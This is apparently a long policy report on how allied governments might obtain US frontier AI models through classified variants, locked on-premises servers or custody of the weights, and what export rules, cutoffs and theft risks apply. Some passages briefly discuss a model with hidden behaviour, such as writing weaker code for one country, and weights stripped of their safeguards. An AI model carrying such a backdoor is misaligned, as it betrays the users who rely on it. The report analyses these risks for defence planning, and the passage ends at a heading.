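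Anthropic has described having much less control over its own models than OpenAI. In a court filing reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), it said that it cannot see how the Pentagon uses a model once it is deployed and has no "kill switch". An ally should find out which arrangement it is being offered, because OpenAI's could let a foreign company's staff check on its secret work and perhaps stop it. The arrangement Anthropic described would give the ally more privacy, but it might get less help when something went wrong.

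### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 it moved to cut Anthropic off and designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

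The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the case went to two courts. In late March, a federal court in California declared the Pentagon's measures unlawful and temporarily blocked them, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. An appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other designation, which kept Anthropic out of new Pentagon contracts but let it work for other agencies. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the later rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, the California court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On September 25, the Washington court upheld its designation two to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November.

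The Washington majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This is compatible with Anthropic's claim that it has no kill switch, because a developer that cannot access a running copy of a model still trains the next version. An ally would face the same risk from the developer, as well as the risk that the US government would direct the developer's actions.

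The military kept using Claude during the dispute. Poulson writes that it supported Maven, Palantir's targeting system, in the war on Iran that began on February 28. Two sources told Axios that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview in April. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models by September 10 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called relying on one model a mistake.

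The Pentagon needed more than six months to replace a deployed model, even with a huge budget and several American developers eager to take over. It could take that long because it had chosen to leave its supplier. An ally whose supplier withdrew might have much less time.

### Five approvals an ally would need

A British intelligence agency that wanted Claude Gov would first need Anthropic's consent. Anthropic built the models exclusively for US national security customers and limits access to people who work in those customers' classified environments, so the agency would be asking for an exception or a new product. Money may not persuade Anthropic, because the full $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon contract is little more than 1% of its revenue for the first half of 2026, and a British order might well be smaller.

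Anthropic would then probably need an export license. The Commerce Department licenses civilian technology with military uses. The State Department licenses items designed for military use and restricts the technical help Americans may give foreign forces with them. A defense-tuned model could fall under either department. The AUKUS defense pact exempts Britain and Australia from some of these licenses. Licenses often name the permitted users and purposes, so passing the model from an intelligence agency to the army could require another approval.

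If the model or its documentation contained American secrets, US officials would also have to approve their disclosure. Under the National Disclosure Policy, they ask whether disclosure serves American foreign policy and defense, whether the recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does, and whether the United States gains at least as much as it gives away.

Markings on documents specify who may receive them. NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", in practice limits a document to US citizens, so even a British officer with the highest clearance may not read it. "REL TO USA, FVEY" allows release to the Five Eyes countries. These markings are separate from the level of secrecy, so Britain may be allowed to see one top secret document but not another.

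Models are hard to fit into this system because nobody can reliably delete a NOFORN paragraph from a model's weights after training, the way an official can delete one from a report before sending it to London. Models also sometimes repeat text they were trained on. If a developer trained a variant on even a few NOFORN documents, officials would probably have to treat the whole model as NOFORN. An ally should therefore ask for a variant trained only on unclassified and releasable material. In its announcement of Claude Gov, Anthropic mentions customer feedback as the basis for the models and does not mention secret documents. If the weights contain no secrets, the disclosure decision could be fairly narrow.

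The same problem comes up when the model is in use. If Americans and Britons share a system, its software has to check each user's nationality before giving the model any documents, because a model with a NOFORN document in its context may reveal the contents to any user who asks.

British security officials would have to accredit the system, meaning approve it for secret data on a British network. They would examine the chips, the software, how updates arrive and who can log in. American approval would help but could not replace British approval. The process can be slow even within the United States, where ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

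Finally, the system would need support staff with clearances that Britain accepts. American engineers would see British secrets and might need US permission to help. The developer's British employees would be easier for Britain to clear, but American export rules could keep them from working on the variant.

### The nearest allied cases

OpenAI's work with NATO comes closest. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* announced that NATO's communications agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to advanced cybersecurity models. Those institutions have used up to 300 billion tokens a month, so the access is more than a trial, but it does not appear to be a classified deployment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Eyes Deal With NATO Days After Sealing Controversial Pentagon Deal* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff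 soon after the Pentagon deal that the company was looking at NATO's classified networks. A spokeswoman then corrected this to unclassified networks.

Australia has had unusually long contact with Anthropic. Poulson reports that its Office of National Intelligence has worked with the company since at least late 2023, but describes no special model. In June 2026 Australian security agencies were due to receive Mythos Preview, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. Companies in Project Glasswing used the same restricted model. Companies that pass OpenAI's vetting can likewise use its more permissive cyber models. The British Ministry of Defence's contract with Google is for on-premises cloud services.

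No one has announced a deal to give an allied government a special model, which is some evidence that no such deal exists. Anthropic and the Pentagon both announced their American arrangements, and a developer would have commercial reasons to advertise an allied one. However, an intelligence agency with such a model might well keep it secret.

Five Eyes membership might not be enough to get a classified variant. The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic's most advanced AI models* points out that the June cutoff spared none of the partners, and compares it with the McMahon Act of 1946, which ended nuclear cooperation with every foreign country. That included Britain, which had shared its early nuclear research with the United States during the war. Full cooperation resumed only after Britain had shown that it could build a bomb itself. If the same holds for AI, the allies most likely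 to get a classified variant are those that can build similar models themselves and so need it least.

### Whose rules would bind an ally's forces

A British unit using an American variant would have to follow British law, the developer's contract and any conditions in the US export license. Because of its training, the model might also refuse requests that all three allowed.

The phrase "all lawful purposes" is ambiguous unless the contract specifies whose law applies. Britain has joined the treaty banning cluster munitions and the United States has not, so a strike plan that uses them may be illegal for a British officer even if it is lawful for an American one. A model tuned for the Pentagon might help the British officer with that plan without flagging the legal problem.

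OpenAI's contract shows how closely such terms can follow one country's law. It cites the US Constitution, American surveillance statutes and a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, and bars deliberate domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons". If Britain signed the same text, it would specifically protect Americans, but not Britons, from British surveillance. Pentagon policy would also help determine when a British commander had to keep control of a weapon. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies in force today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. An ally would want the same protection based on its own laws.

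Britain's Ministry of Defence instructs officials, in its AI directive JSP 936, to assess foreign export controls so that the ministry keeps the freedom to "maintain, modify, upgrade and operate the AI", according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) by CSIS, an American think tank. The ministry would struggle to keep that freedom with a variant supplied on OpenAI's terms, because OpenAI controls the safety software and can end the contract for a breach. CSIS adds that the ministry's standard contract conditions were not written for model weights or training data.

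The ally could reduce the risk of a dispute by testing the variant on its own lawful but sensitive tasks before relying on it. The ministry is piloting the AI Model Arena, which tests models in realistic missions, though CSIS notes that the program is not permanent. The contract should also require the model to keep running during a dispute. Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over principles in court for months, and an army in the middle of an operation could not wait that long.

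### Value for defense and for the rest of the country

For defense, a classified variant could give an ally such as Britain more of what it lacks than any amount of ordinary API capacity. Analysts could use it on intercepted messages, war plans and flaws in secret systems. If the developer tuned the model to British doctrine or to the languages British analysts need, Britain would also regain some freedom to adapt it. Staff who worked beside the developer's engineers would gain useful experience in deploying models, but not in training them from scratch.

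The ally might still be well behind commercial users. One American official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official also complained of being unable to use an API or build agents on the Pentagon's unclassified platform. Others evidently could build agents there, since the Pentagon said in May that its staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of them, according to DefenseScoop. The comparison with Claude is one person's estimate, but it suggests that even the supplier state's own military may have trouble turning access to good models into good tools.

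Hospitals, banks and software companies would get almost nothing from a classified variant, since they cannot use a system on a secret network. The ally would also earn no income from the model. A government that accepted a classified variant as its main compensation would protect its armed forces but leave its economy on ordinary commercial terms. It might also lose some bargaining power if Washington thought the defense deal had met the ally's needs.

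### How access could lapse without a ban

The developer could stop sending new versions. The installed model would keep working, but a variant for cyber defense would quickly become outdated. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models, so attackers could download one equally good at hacking within about half a year of the variant's release.

An ally could also stop receiving updates if the developer trained the next version on material marked NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals). American officials could then withhold that version without having decided to restrict that ally in particular. The ally's own accreditors might also be too slow to approve updates. CSIS cites the European Defence Agency's finding that defense AI needs updates faster than a full approval process allows, and recommends a quicker route for routine updates.

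Loss of support would be more disruptive. If the developer reassigned its cleared engineers or their permission to help expired, the ally would have to diagnose faults in a system it did not build. Its security officials would also struggle to renew the system's accreditation without the developer's information about newly found flaws and repairs. They might have to switch the system off even without an order from Washington.

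Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 as a side effect of the controls on foreign users. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), an official explained that the agency's red teams, which attack its own systems to find weaknesses, had been allowed to use Mythos only through Project Glasswing. A second source said the agency might still have earlier versions under prior arrangements. An ally would be safer with its own contract for each version than with a place in a developer's program.

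The speed of a cutoff would depend mostly on who ran the machines. Under an arrangement like OpenAI's, the developer might be able to stop the service almost at once. A copy of the kind Anthropic described could run until its accreditation expired or its flaws became too dangerous. CSIS recommends setting minimum notice periods and naming a successor in advance. A second American variant would need all the same approvals, so the ally's quickest replacement would probably be an open-weight model that it had already tuned and accredited on the same network.

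## Sovereign on-premises deployment

Governments ask for "sovereign" AI partly because they fear being cut off. Vendors use the word for data residency, locally operated clouds and disconnected machines, which protect an ally from a cutoff to very different degrees.

Data residency means the ally's data stays inside its borders, as it does for Canadian and Japanese customers who choose local processing for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This may satisfy a privacy law, but Google still runs the machines, so an order like the one in June 2026 would stop the service as quickly as it would stop any other API.

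In a locally operated cloud, a domestic company runs the data center using an American company's software. Google's partners for this in Europe include the French defense company Thales and its cloud business S3NS, according to LeMagIT's *Cloud « souverain »* (2026). Google announced in November that it would bring Gemini to Cloud Dedicated, its product for such clouds (Fraga, *Google prepara Gemini para ambientes de nuvem isolados e altamente seguros*, 2026). Local staff could refuse an American order to switch the service off, but they would still need Google for updates and new models.

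An air-gapped machine is located at the ally's site and has no link to the developer or the internet, so nobody can switch it off remotely. Its operators may still be foreign. With *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, the customer can have Google, a partner or both run the system, and can specify the citizenship and security clearances required of staff.

### How confidential computing works

An ordinary computer can store a file in encrypted form, but it has to decrypt the file to use it, and an administrator can then copy it from memory. A developer that installed its weights on such a machine would in effect be giving them away. Confidential computing is a set of processor features that keep a program's memory unreadable to everyone else on the machine, including its owner. A model protected this way starts up in five steps:

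1. The developer encrypts the weights with a secret key and sends them over a network or on a storage device. The ally can make as many copies of this file as it likes, because they are useless without the key.
2. As the machine starts, it computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each piece of software before running it, and combines this with the fingerprint of everything that ran earlier. In symbols, m₂ = H(m₁, c₂), where H is the hash function, m₁ is the fingerprint so far and c₂ is the next piece of code. Changing one character anywhere changes the final value.
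3. The processor signs the final fingerprint with a private key tied to that chip. This is attestation. The signed report also contains a random number that the checker has just supplied, so nobody can reuse an old report, and a public key that the protected software has just generated.
4. A checking service confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches software the developer has approved. It then encrypts the key to the weights with the public key from the report and sends it back. Only the protected software can open it.
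5. The protected software decrypts the weights inside the shielded memory. Administrators can send requests and read answers, but if they copy the memory they get only encrypted data.

Google Cloud documents much of this for one version of Gemini. The model runs in confidential virtual machines (software computers with shielded memory), which Google checks through an Intel attestation service. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, this protects both the weights and the customer's prompts. NVIDIA adds similar protection to its graphics chips, which do most of the computation. Google's technical page does not describe how the key is released, so the fourth step is an inference from how such systems usually work.

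The customer also needs a subscription to the Intel service that certifies its processors, so an ally depends on Intel as well as Google before it can use the model.

The protection is strong but not perfect. Academic researchers have extracted secrets from some Intel processors by attaching equipment to the memory, and a government that had the machine for years could spend far more time and money on the attempt.

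### Gemini in the customer's own building

Google Distributed Cloud is Google's cloud software, packaged to run in a customer's building. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes an air-gapped version that runs on Google-supplied hardware and a connected version that runs on the customer's hardware while Google manages the software. Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped version on August 27, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). The connected version entered public preview a week later.

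To install the connected version, a customer buys a particular Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, sends Google the server's identification numbers and waits for a Google technician to visit. The software will not run on any other configuration. Google's largest models may not fit on this server. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the eight together could hold about 1.1 trillion weights at one byte each, with no memory left for processing requests.

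One server would not serve many users either. At 500 tokens a second per chip, the rate assumed earlier for reserved capacity, it could run 80 agents at once, so 50,000 agents would need 625 servers. A small model would probably run faster.

In April 2026 Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, began previewing Gemini on a single locked server of this kind. The customer may own the server, and Cirrascale offers it connected or air-gapped. The description of its protections in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) comes from Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, not from tests. He says the model exists only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, at which point "the model is gone". If someone tampers with the protections, he says, the server shuts down, records a marker and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

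Driggers also called the model "full blown Gemini", with nothing missing. In its announcement the same day, Google mentioned only the latest models in Flash, its faster and cheaper line. In October, air-gapped customers got general access to Gemini 3.5 Flash (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*). Google released a new flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, that same week (Deutscher, 2026, *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*), so an air-gapped ally may be getting a good model but is not getting Google's best.

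### Whether Britain's £400 million buys Gemini

In September 2025 the British Ministry of Defence awarded Google a £400 million contract for a sovereign cloud built on the air-gapped version. Google Cloud promised to keep critical data in Britain under the ministry's direct control, and to hire a specialist British team to manage the technology. Government Transformation's *MOD strikes £400m Google Cloud deal to strengthen defence and data security* describes the purpose as modernizing how Britain and the United States exchange classified information.

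Neither the ministry nor Google has publicly confirmed that the contract includes Gemini. In its announcement, Google promises "advanced AI and machine learning tools" without naming the model. Gemini had become available on the same platform 16 days earlier, so the ministry could presumably order it. But the phrase could just as well refer to older tools. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* lists tools for translating 105 languages and for converting scanned pages and speech into text. Gemini may also cost extra, since Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* describes a separate license for each server that runs it.

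The contract clearly buys Britain somewhere to run Gemini, but it may or may not include the model itself, and Google's public documentation does little to settle the question. As of June 2026, Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models*, the list for the air-gapped version, showed only two models, both of which convert text into numbers for searching, although Gemini had been on sale for that version for nine months.

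Australia has taken a similar path. In December, its Department of Defence signed a multi-year standing offer with Google that sets terms for future orders of an air-gapped cloud (Australian Department of Defence, 2025). The evidence for Singapore is more direct. When Google launched Gemini on the platform, it named three Singaporean government technology agencies among the customers that had given it encouraging early feedback.

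*Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) reports that the US government had authorized the air-gapped platform for Secret and Top Secret work by April 2025. That authorization may speed up an ally's own accreditation.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google offered on-premises deployment before OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* reported that neither company let customers run its latest models on their own premises. Microsoft could move the access points for OpenAI's models closer to a customer's data, but had no on-premises version of the service.

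There is less public evidence for 2026. In April, VentureBeat asked Driggers about Microsoft's on-premises deployments with OpenAI models and about Outposts, Amazon's hardware for customers' own sites. Driggers, who was selling a competing product, replied that Cirrascale's was very different because its server runs the actual model outside the developer's cloud. Driggers expected other frontier developers to follow Google soon.

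OpenAI and Anthropic serve classified American networks, but so far only from the cloud. An ally can order Gemini as a product for its own site, but it would probably have to negotiate a new kind of deal to run Claude or GPT-6 there. Because competition among developers is weak here, an ally cannot easily use one vendor's offer to get better terms from another.

### A cutoff hour by hour

The table covers a scenario in which Washington orders Google to stop serving an ally and Google ends all contact with the ally's machines. It separates what vendors document or report from what is only inferred.

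| Event | Connected machine | Disconnected machine |
|---|---|---|
| Network lost | Gemini stops after 30 minutes (documented) | No effect (documented for the platform) |
| Restart | Gemini stays off without Google (inferred) | Model leaves memory (reported by Cirrascale); reloading without the supplier is uncertain |
| License expires | Google can stop the service remotely (inferred) | Model stops on a set date, or the ally is merely in breach of contract (inferred) |
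| Part fails | Google may have to approve the repaired machine (inferred) | Capacity falls as spares run out (inferred) |
| A year without updates | Gemini has been off since the first night (documented shutdown rule) | System runs on without security patches (inferred from the support policy) |

A connected machine exchanges a regular signal, called a heartbeat, with Google to keep its attestation current. If the signal fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the confidential virtual machines shut down until it returns. If the signal failed at midnight, officials could keep using Gemini until about half past twelve.

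Losing the site's internet connection would shut off the ally's model, just as an American order would. In a war, an enemy could cut that connection even if Washington and Google both wanted to keep the model running.

The rest of the system lasts longer. Under Google Cloud's *Survivability mode*, ordinary programs on a connected cluster can run for up to seven days without contact, though software updates and hardware repairs stop at once. A machine that restarts during that week cannot rejoin the cluster unless the ministry has set an offline reboot window in advance, which can last up to seven days. Google wrote these rules for faults, so we can only infer that they would apply to a deliberate cutoff. After a week, the ministry might lose its local databases as well as Gemini.

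Connected deployment keeps sensitive data on premises, which may be all that a hospital needs. But it protects against a cutoff little better than an API does, because it would stop working half an hour after access was cut off.

### A disconnected machine month by month

Google's data sheet describes the air-gapped version as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". If outside access were cut off at midnight, officials would carry on working the next morning, and their first worry would be a power cut.

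The server can reload the model by itself after a restart if it keeps an encrypted copy of the weights on disk and can check its own software. If the weights are lost when the power goes off, someone outside has to supply the model again, which nobody will do for an ally whose access has been cut off. The connected server has six large drives for the machines that run Gemini, which suggests that it stores a copy. However, VentureBeat reports that Cirrascale's server keeps none of the model on permanent storage. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains how to carry software in on a portable drive but does not describe restarting Gemini.

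Before it signs, an ally can test whether the model will restart in isolation by unplugging a machine, cutting off every outside connection and turning the machine on again. If the model does not come back, the ally will need batteries and a generator to keep the machine running through power cuts. These would be cheap for one server, since the power supplies in Google's certified server total less than 17 kilowatts. But the ally would also have to avoid every repair or update that required a restart, which it could not do for long.

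Dell describes the license as a predictable cost per server but doesn't say what happens when it expires. If only the contract enforces expiry, the model keeps running and the ally has to decide whether to break the agreement. If the software checks the date, the model stops when the license expires, even on a disconnected machine. A built-in expiry date is the easiest way for a developer to end access on such a machine, so an ally should assume there is one until a trial license has expired on a test machine without stopping the model.

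Pricing may also matter, because a supplier that charges per token needs some way to collect usage figures from a machine it cannot contact. A flat rate removes that reason for regular contact. Cirrascale offers per-user, per-token and flat per-server pricing.

A hardware failure could end access at any time. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, customers maintain the connected server themselves, but Google uses the machine's identification numbers to set up attestation, so replacing a processor may require Google's approval. Hardware for the air-gapped version comes through Google's partners, who would probably have to obey the same American order. Spare servers would help only if Google had approved them before the cutoff. A mistake in repairing a Cirrascale server might trigger the tamper marker, and the ally would have nowhere to send the machine.

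A lack of updates causes harm more slowly. Google Cloud's *Software support and deprecation policy* provides one year of support for each minor version of the air-gapped software, starting from its release. Customers must install each version within 60 days, or 120 at the latest. A ministry that used all 120 days would have about eight months of support left, after which Google would stop supplying patches. The software would presumably keep running, since nothing in the policy makes it stop.

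The missing patches would accumulate. In January 2026, Google Cloud (2026) issued an update that fixed more than 20 known vulnerabilities. An air gap keeps out attackers on the internet, but it does not stop a disloyal employee or an infected storage device. Ordinary bugs would also remain. The July *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.16.2 release notes* (Google Cloud, 2026) list a fix for a fault that prevented some eight-GPU virtual machines from being created on newly reinstalled servers. An ally without that update might discover the fault while trying to replace a broken machine.

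If access returned after a year, the ministry could not upgrade directly to the newest software, because Google requires customers to install every minor version in order. Cirrascale's most isolated customers get a new model by exchanging their old server for another. An ally that expected trouble should insist on having the new server working before giving up the old one.

The air-gapped platform also supports open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and the French company Mistral's models, so an ally could keep an open-weight fallback on the same platform as Gemini. The fallback would not depend on Gemini's license, but broken hardware and unpatched software would affect both models.

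### The price of the lock

Confidential computing protects the developer by releasing the key to the weights only to software that the developer has approved, running on hardware that it accepts. This also keeps the ally dependent, because it cannot repair that software, move the weights to another machine or build a better version without permission. A disconnected model has no way to send secrets out, but the ally cannot search the weights for hidden behavior, so it has to take the developer's word that the model contains no unwanted instructions.

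The lock also limits how far the ally can adapt the model. Google suggests that customers give Gemini relevant documents with each request instead of retraining it. A ministry can do this with secret files it would never send abroad, which is an advantage over an API. Its staff would also learn to run AI hardware, though not to build a model.

Developers reasonably reply that without the lock they would not install the model abroad at all. Anyone who copied the weights could remove the model's safeguards and run it indefinitely, and the developer could not recall the copy. NVIDIA credits the confidential computing in its Blackwell chips with making on-premises Gemini possible. For most allies, the realistic alternative to a locked Gemini is an API or a weaker open-weight model, since a readable copy would require a very different agreement.

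But copy protection does not need a heartbeat. Google sells Gemini on air-gapped machines, so it evidently accepts the risk for some customers. The heartbeat does improve security, because it lets Google react quickly if someone attacks a machine or the model turns out to be dangerous. After the dispute over the Fable jailbreak, few developers would readily give up that ability. The heartbeat also gives the supplier state a way to shut off a model running on the ally's premises.

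An ally has a better chance of winning concessions on how the model can be shut off than on the protections that keep its weights secret. It could ask for a machine that restarts without outside help, a license that lasts several years, and spare servers that Google has already approved. None of these would let the ally read the weights. In return, Google might want its own guards or regular inspections at the site. The US government may be harder to persuade, because the ability to stop the model remotely could be its main reason for allowing the export.

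## Custody of model weights

An ally with custody of a model's weights can open the model itself and use it without anyone's permission, whereas a developer that installs a locked model on an ally's premises keeps control of the key. No American developer is publicly known to have given an allied government custody of a frontier model's weights, so the evidence comes from proposals, an American export rule that lasted four months, and what outsiders know about how well developers protect their own copies.

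### What a readable copy permits

An ally with a readable copy of the weights can run the model for anyone it likes, for as long as it has working chips. It sets the quotas and usage policy, but it also has to supply the safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the security blog rud.is, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights and differ in the classifiers that screen their traffic. A government that received only Fable's weights would in effect have Mythos, and would need its own filters to stop a dishonest employee from misusing it.

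The ally can retrain the model by any method, including full fine-tuning, on documents that never leave its network. It keeps the retrained model even if the developer retires the version it started from.

An ally that holds the weights can also inspect the model. Its staff can record the numbers that pass between the model's layers while it runs, alter them, and look for hidden behavior, such as writing weaker code when a request mentions a particular country. But nobody can yet read weights the way a programmer reads source code, and a search that finds no hidden behavior doesn't prove there is none.

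Finally, the ally can make copies. If it kept a copy in each of three cities, it would not lose the model to a fire, a failed disk or a disloyal administrator.

### What the copy lacks

Weights contain no usable record of how the developer trained them. An ally could train the model further but could not repeat the original run, because it would not have the data or the code. If it found that bad data had given the model a flaw, it could try to train the flaw away but could not remove the data and start again.

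The ally would also lack the people who made the model and what they learned from failed experiments. It would receive the next model only if the agreement provided for it.

A less obvious omission is the serving software, the programs developers write for their own use to divide a model among many chips and process many requests together. An ally that received the weights without it could still run the model, but perhaps much more slowly and at a much higher cost per answer. The ally should ask for the software, and for engineers to install it, in the same contract as the weights.

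### Easy to store, hard to serve

A model with 2.8 trillion weights, or parameters, takes up 1.4 terabytes at four bits per weight and fits on one portable drive. A 16-bit version, which is better for retraining, would take up 5.6 terabytes. Either version would cost a government very little to store.

A model's weights have to be in the memory of AI chips for it to answer requests. Ten NVIDIA H200s could just hold the four-bit version, leaving 10 gigabytes for all the text that users send. Two eight-chip servers are a more sensible minimum and would leave about 850 gigabytes. At the rate assumed earlier, the two servers would produce 8,000 tokens a second, enough for 160 agents.

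To run 50,000 agents, the ally would need about 5,000 chips, the same number as with reserved capacity, or 25,000 at the slower rate of 100 tokens a second. By Woodward and Rogoyski's ratios, 5,000 chips would draw 6.5 to 9 megawatts.

Some allies already have that many chips. According to Abecassis and colleagues, Germany's public supercomputer Jupiter has 24,000. That is close to the number needed at the slower rate. But scientists use Jupiter, and a government could not take it over for long without stopping their work. An ally that accepted a copy of the weights but bought only two servers could run the model for a few small teams.

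### Why nobody can recall it

A developer can close an API account without the ally's help, but to recall weights it would have to rely on the ally's honesty. The ally's officials could return the drive holding the weights, or delete the files while inspectors watched, but they could not prove that no other copy existed. The developer would still have some ways to put pressure on the ally, though most would be slow.

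Withholding the next model is probably the strongest leverage over an ally that already holds weights. AISI measured open-weight models as four to seven months behind in hacking. If that gap holds, an ally that received a frontier model in January and nothing afterwards would by late summer have a model no better at hacking than one anybody could download. Its other abilities might stay valuable for longer, but customers with the developer's newer models would be ahead in those too.

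The US government could also stop sales of chips and spare parts. Installed chips would keep running for years, so this would limit growth long before it stopped the service. Without the developer's support, the ally would have to write its own defenses against new jailbreaks.

Legal penalties may work faster. American export law can forbid a foreign holder from transferring an item, even within its own country. A defense ministry might ignore an American fine, but the companies that run its data centers would find that much harder if they did business in the United States or bought American chips. A ministry that depended on these companies could keep the model but lose the people who operate it, so the ally should have government staff who can run the servers.

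The agreement should also specify whether the ally may sell access. If a British body could sell access to British firms, Britain would keep some of the income that goes abroad under every kind of API contract. A developer would probably resist this more than government use, because those firms are its customers.

### What the supplier would object to

A developer that gave an ally its weights would lose the ally's per-token payments and some of its protection against distillation, in which customers use a model's answers to train a rival. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic considers a distillation attempt successful if someone collects about 10,000 transcripts and they clearly improve another model at high-risk tasks. To make this harder, Anthropic shows customers summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the original. An ally with the weights would see the full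 reasoning, and its two servers would produce 10,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each in about three and a half hours.

The developer would also be unable to monitor for misuse. Anthropic is moving toward keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, because a hacking campaign may consist of requests that each look harmless. It says it caught several attacks only by comparing many requests over time. An ally's security service could monitor use of its own copy, and might do it well, but Anthropic would have no way to check.

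In December 2024, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, set out the arguments of US officials and experts. Those who favored a strategy of control wanted to keep frontier weights inside a small group of countries. They feared that a host state with physical access to a data center could steal a model more easily, or seize the building if a breakthrough seemed near. They were mainly concerned about the Gulf states. They would still have included the Five Eyes countries in this group, and probably Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

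Another of their arguments, which also applies to close allies, is that if the United States exports weights and large clusters of chips, more countries may join the race to build advanced AI, and each may take more risks with safety to keep up. A finished model would help such a country less than this argument implies, because the country would still need data, staff and computing power for its own training runs. The model would help most if it could do much of the research itself.

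### Whether anyone can keep weights safe

The main objection to giving an ally custody of model weights is that they could be stolen. If China stole a frontier model from a British server, it would have the same model as Britain, and neither Britain nor the developer could get it back.

The usual measure of security for model weights is a five-level scale that the research institute RAND published in 2024. A site at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 is meant to stop ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 is meant to stop those states' top-priority operations.

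*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) said that no company had reached level 3. The latest evidence is only slightly better. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says two people familiar with security reviews told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says the same report placed both companies below level 3.

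Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. This is a fair complaint about the exact level, but Anthropic agrees with the main conclusion. In its August risk report, it said that its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or nation-state attackers with new chains of unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer could stop them. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the *Guardian* much the same in October.

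Some weaker evidence comes from actual attacks. Harjas (2026) writes in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. Developers guard weights more closely than staff accounts, so this doesn't show that Hacktron could have taken a model.

Developers are trying to improve their security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It also requires two people to approve any access to weights and limits how fast data can leave.

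Limiting network speed is a simple way to give defenders much more time to notice a theft. A thief could send out 1.4 terabytes in 19 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but would need 13 days at 10 megabits a second. A network limit would not stop someone from walking out with a drive, so the site also needs guards and searches.

An ally would have to match all of this, and no public assessment rates an allied site on RAND's scale. Some allied governments may be better at parts of it than the developers are. Belfield explains that levels 4 and 5 would require a wrenching change of culture at an AI company, with windowless rooms, no personal devices, and vetting of employees' finances and relationships. Intelligence agencies already work like this. But a copy that serves 50,000 agents across the civil service would be far less safe than one locked in a vault as insurance, because it needs many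 network connections and administrators, and an attacker could get in through any of them.

### How much risk a second site adds

Suppose a state has a 10% chance of stealing the model from its developer in a given year and a 2% chance of stealing the ally's copy. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.90 × 0.98, or 11.8%, so the ally's copy adds 1.8 percentage points. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a developer with poor security has a weak case for refusing a careful ally because of the risk of theft.

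The objection gets stronger as developers reduce their own risk. If Anthropic's risk fell to 1% and the ally's stayed at 2%, the combined risk would be about 3%, three times the risk without the ally. The ally would also have to worry about shared flaws, since an attacker who found a hole in the serving software could use it at both sites.

Developers already spread their models across many data centers. Anthropic cites this as one reason weights are getting harder to protect, because new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies. For a company that rents from several cloud operators, a well-guarded government site would be one more location, and perhaps one of the more secure.

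Supporters of a strict American policy can point to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and British citizen who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Belfield calls him perhaps the most important spy in the Manhattan Project, but notes that several of the others were Americans.

### The export rule of January 2025

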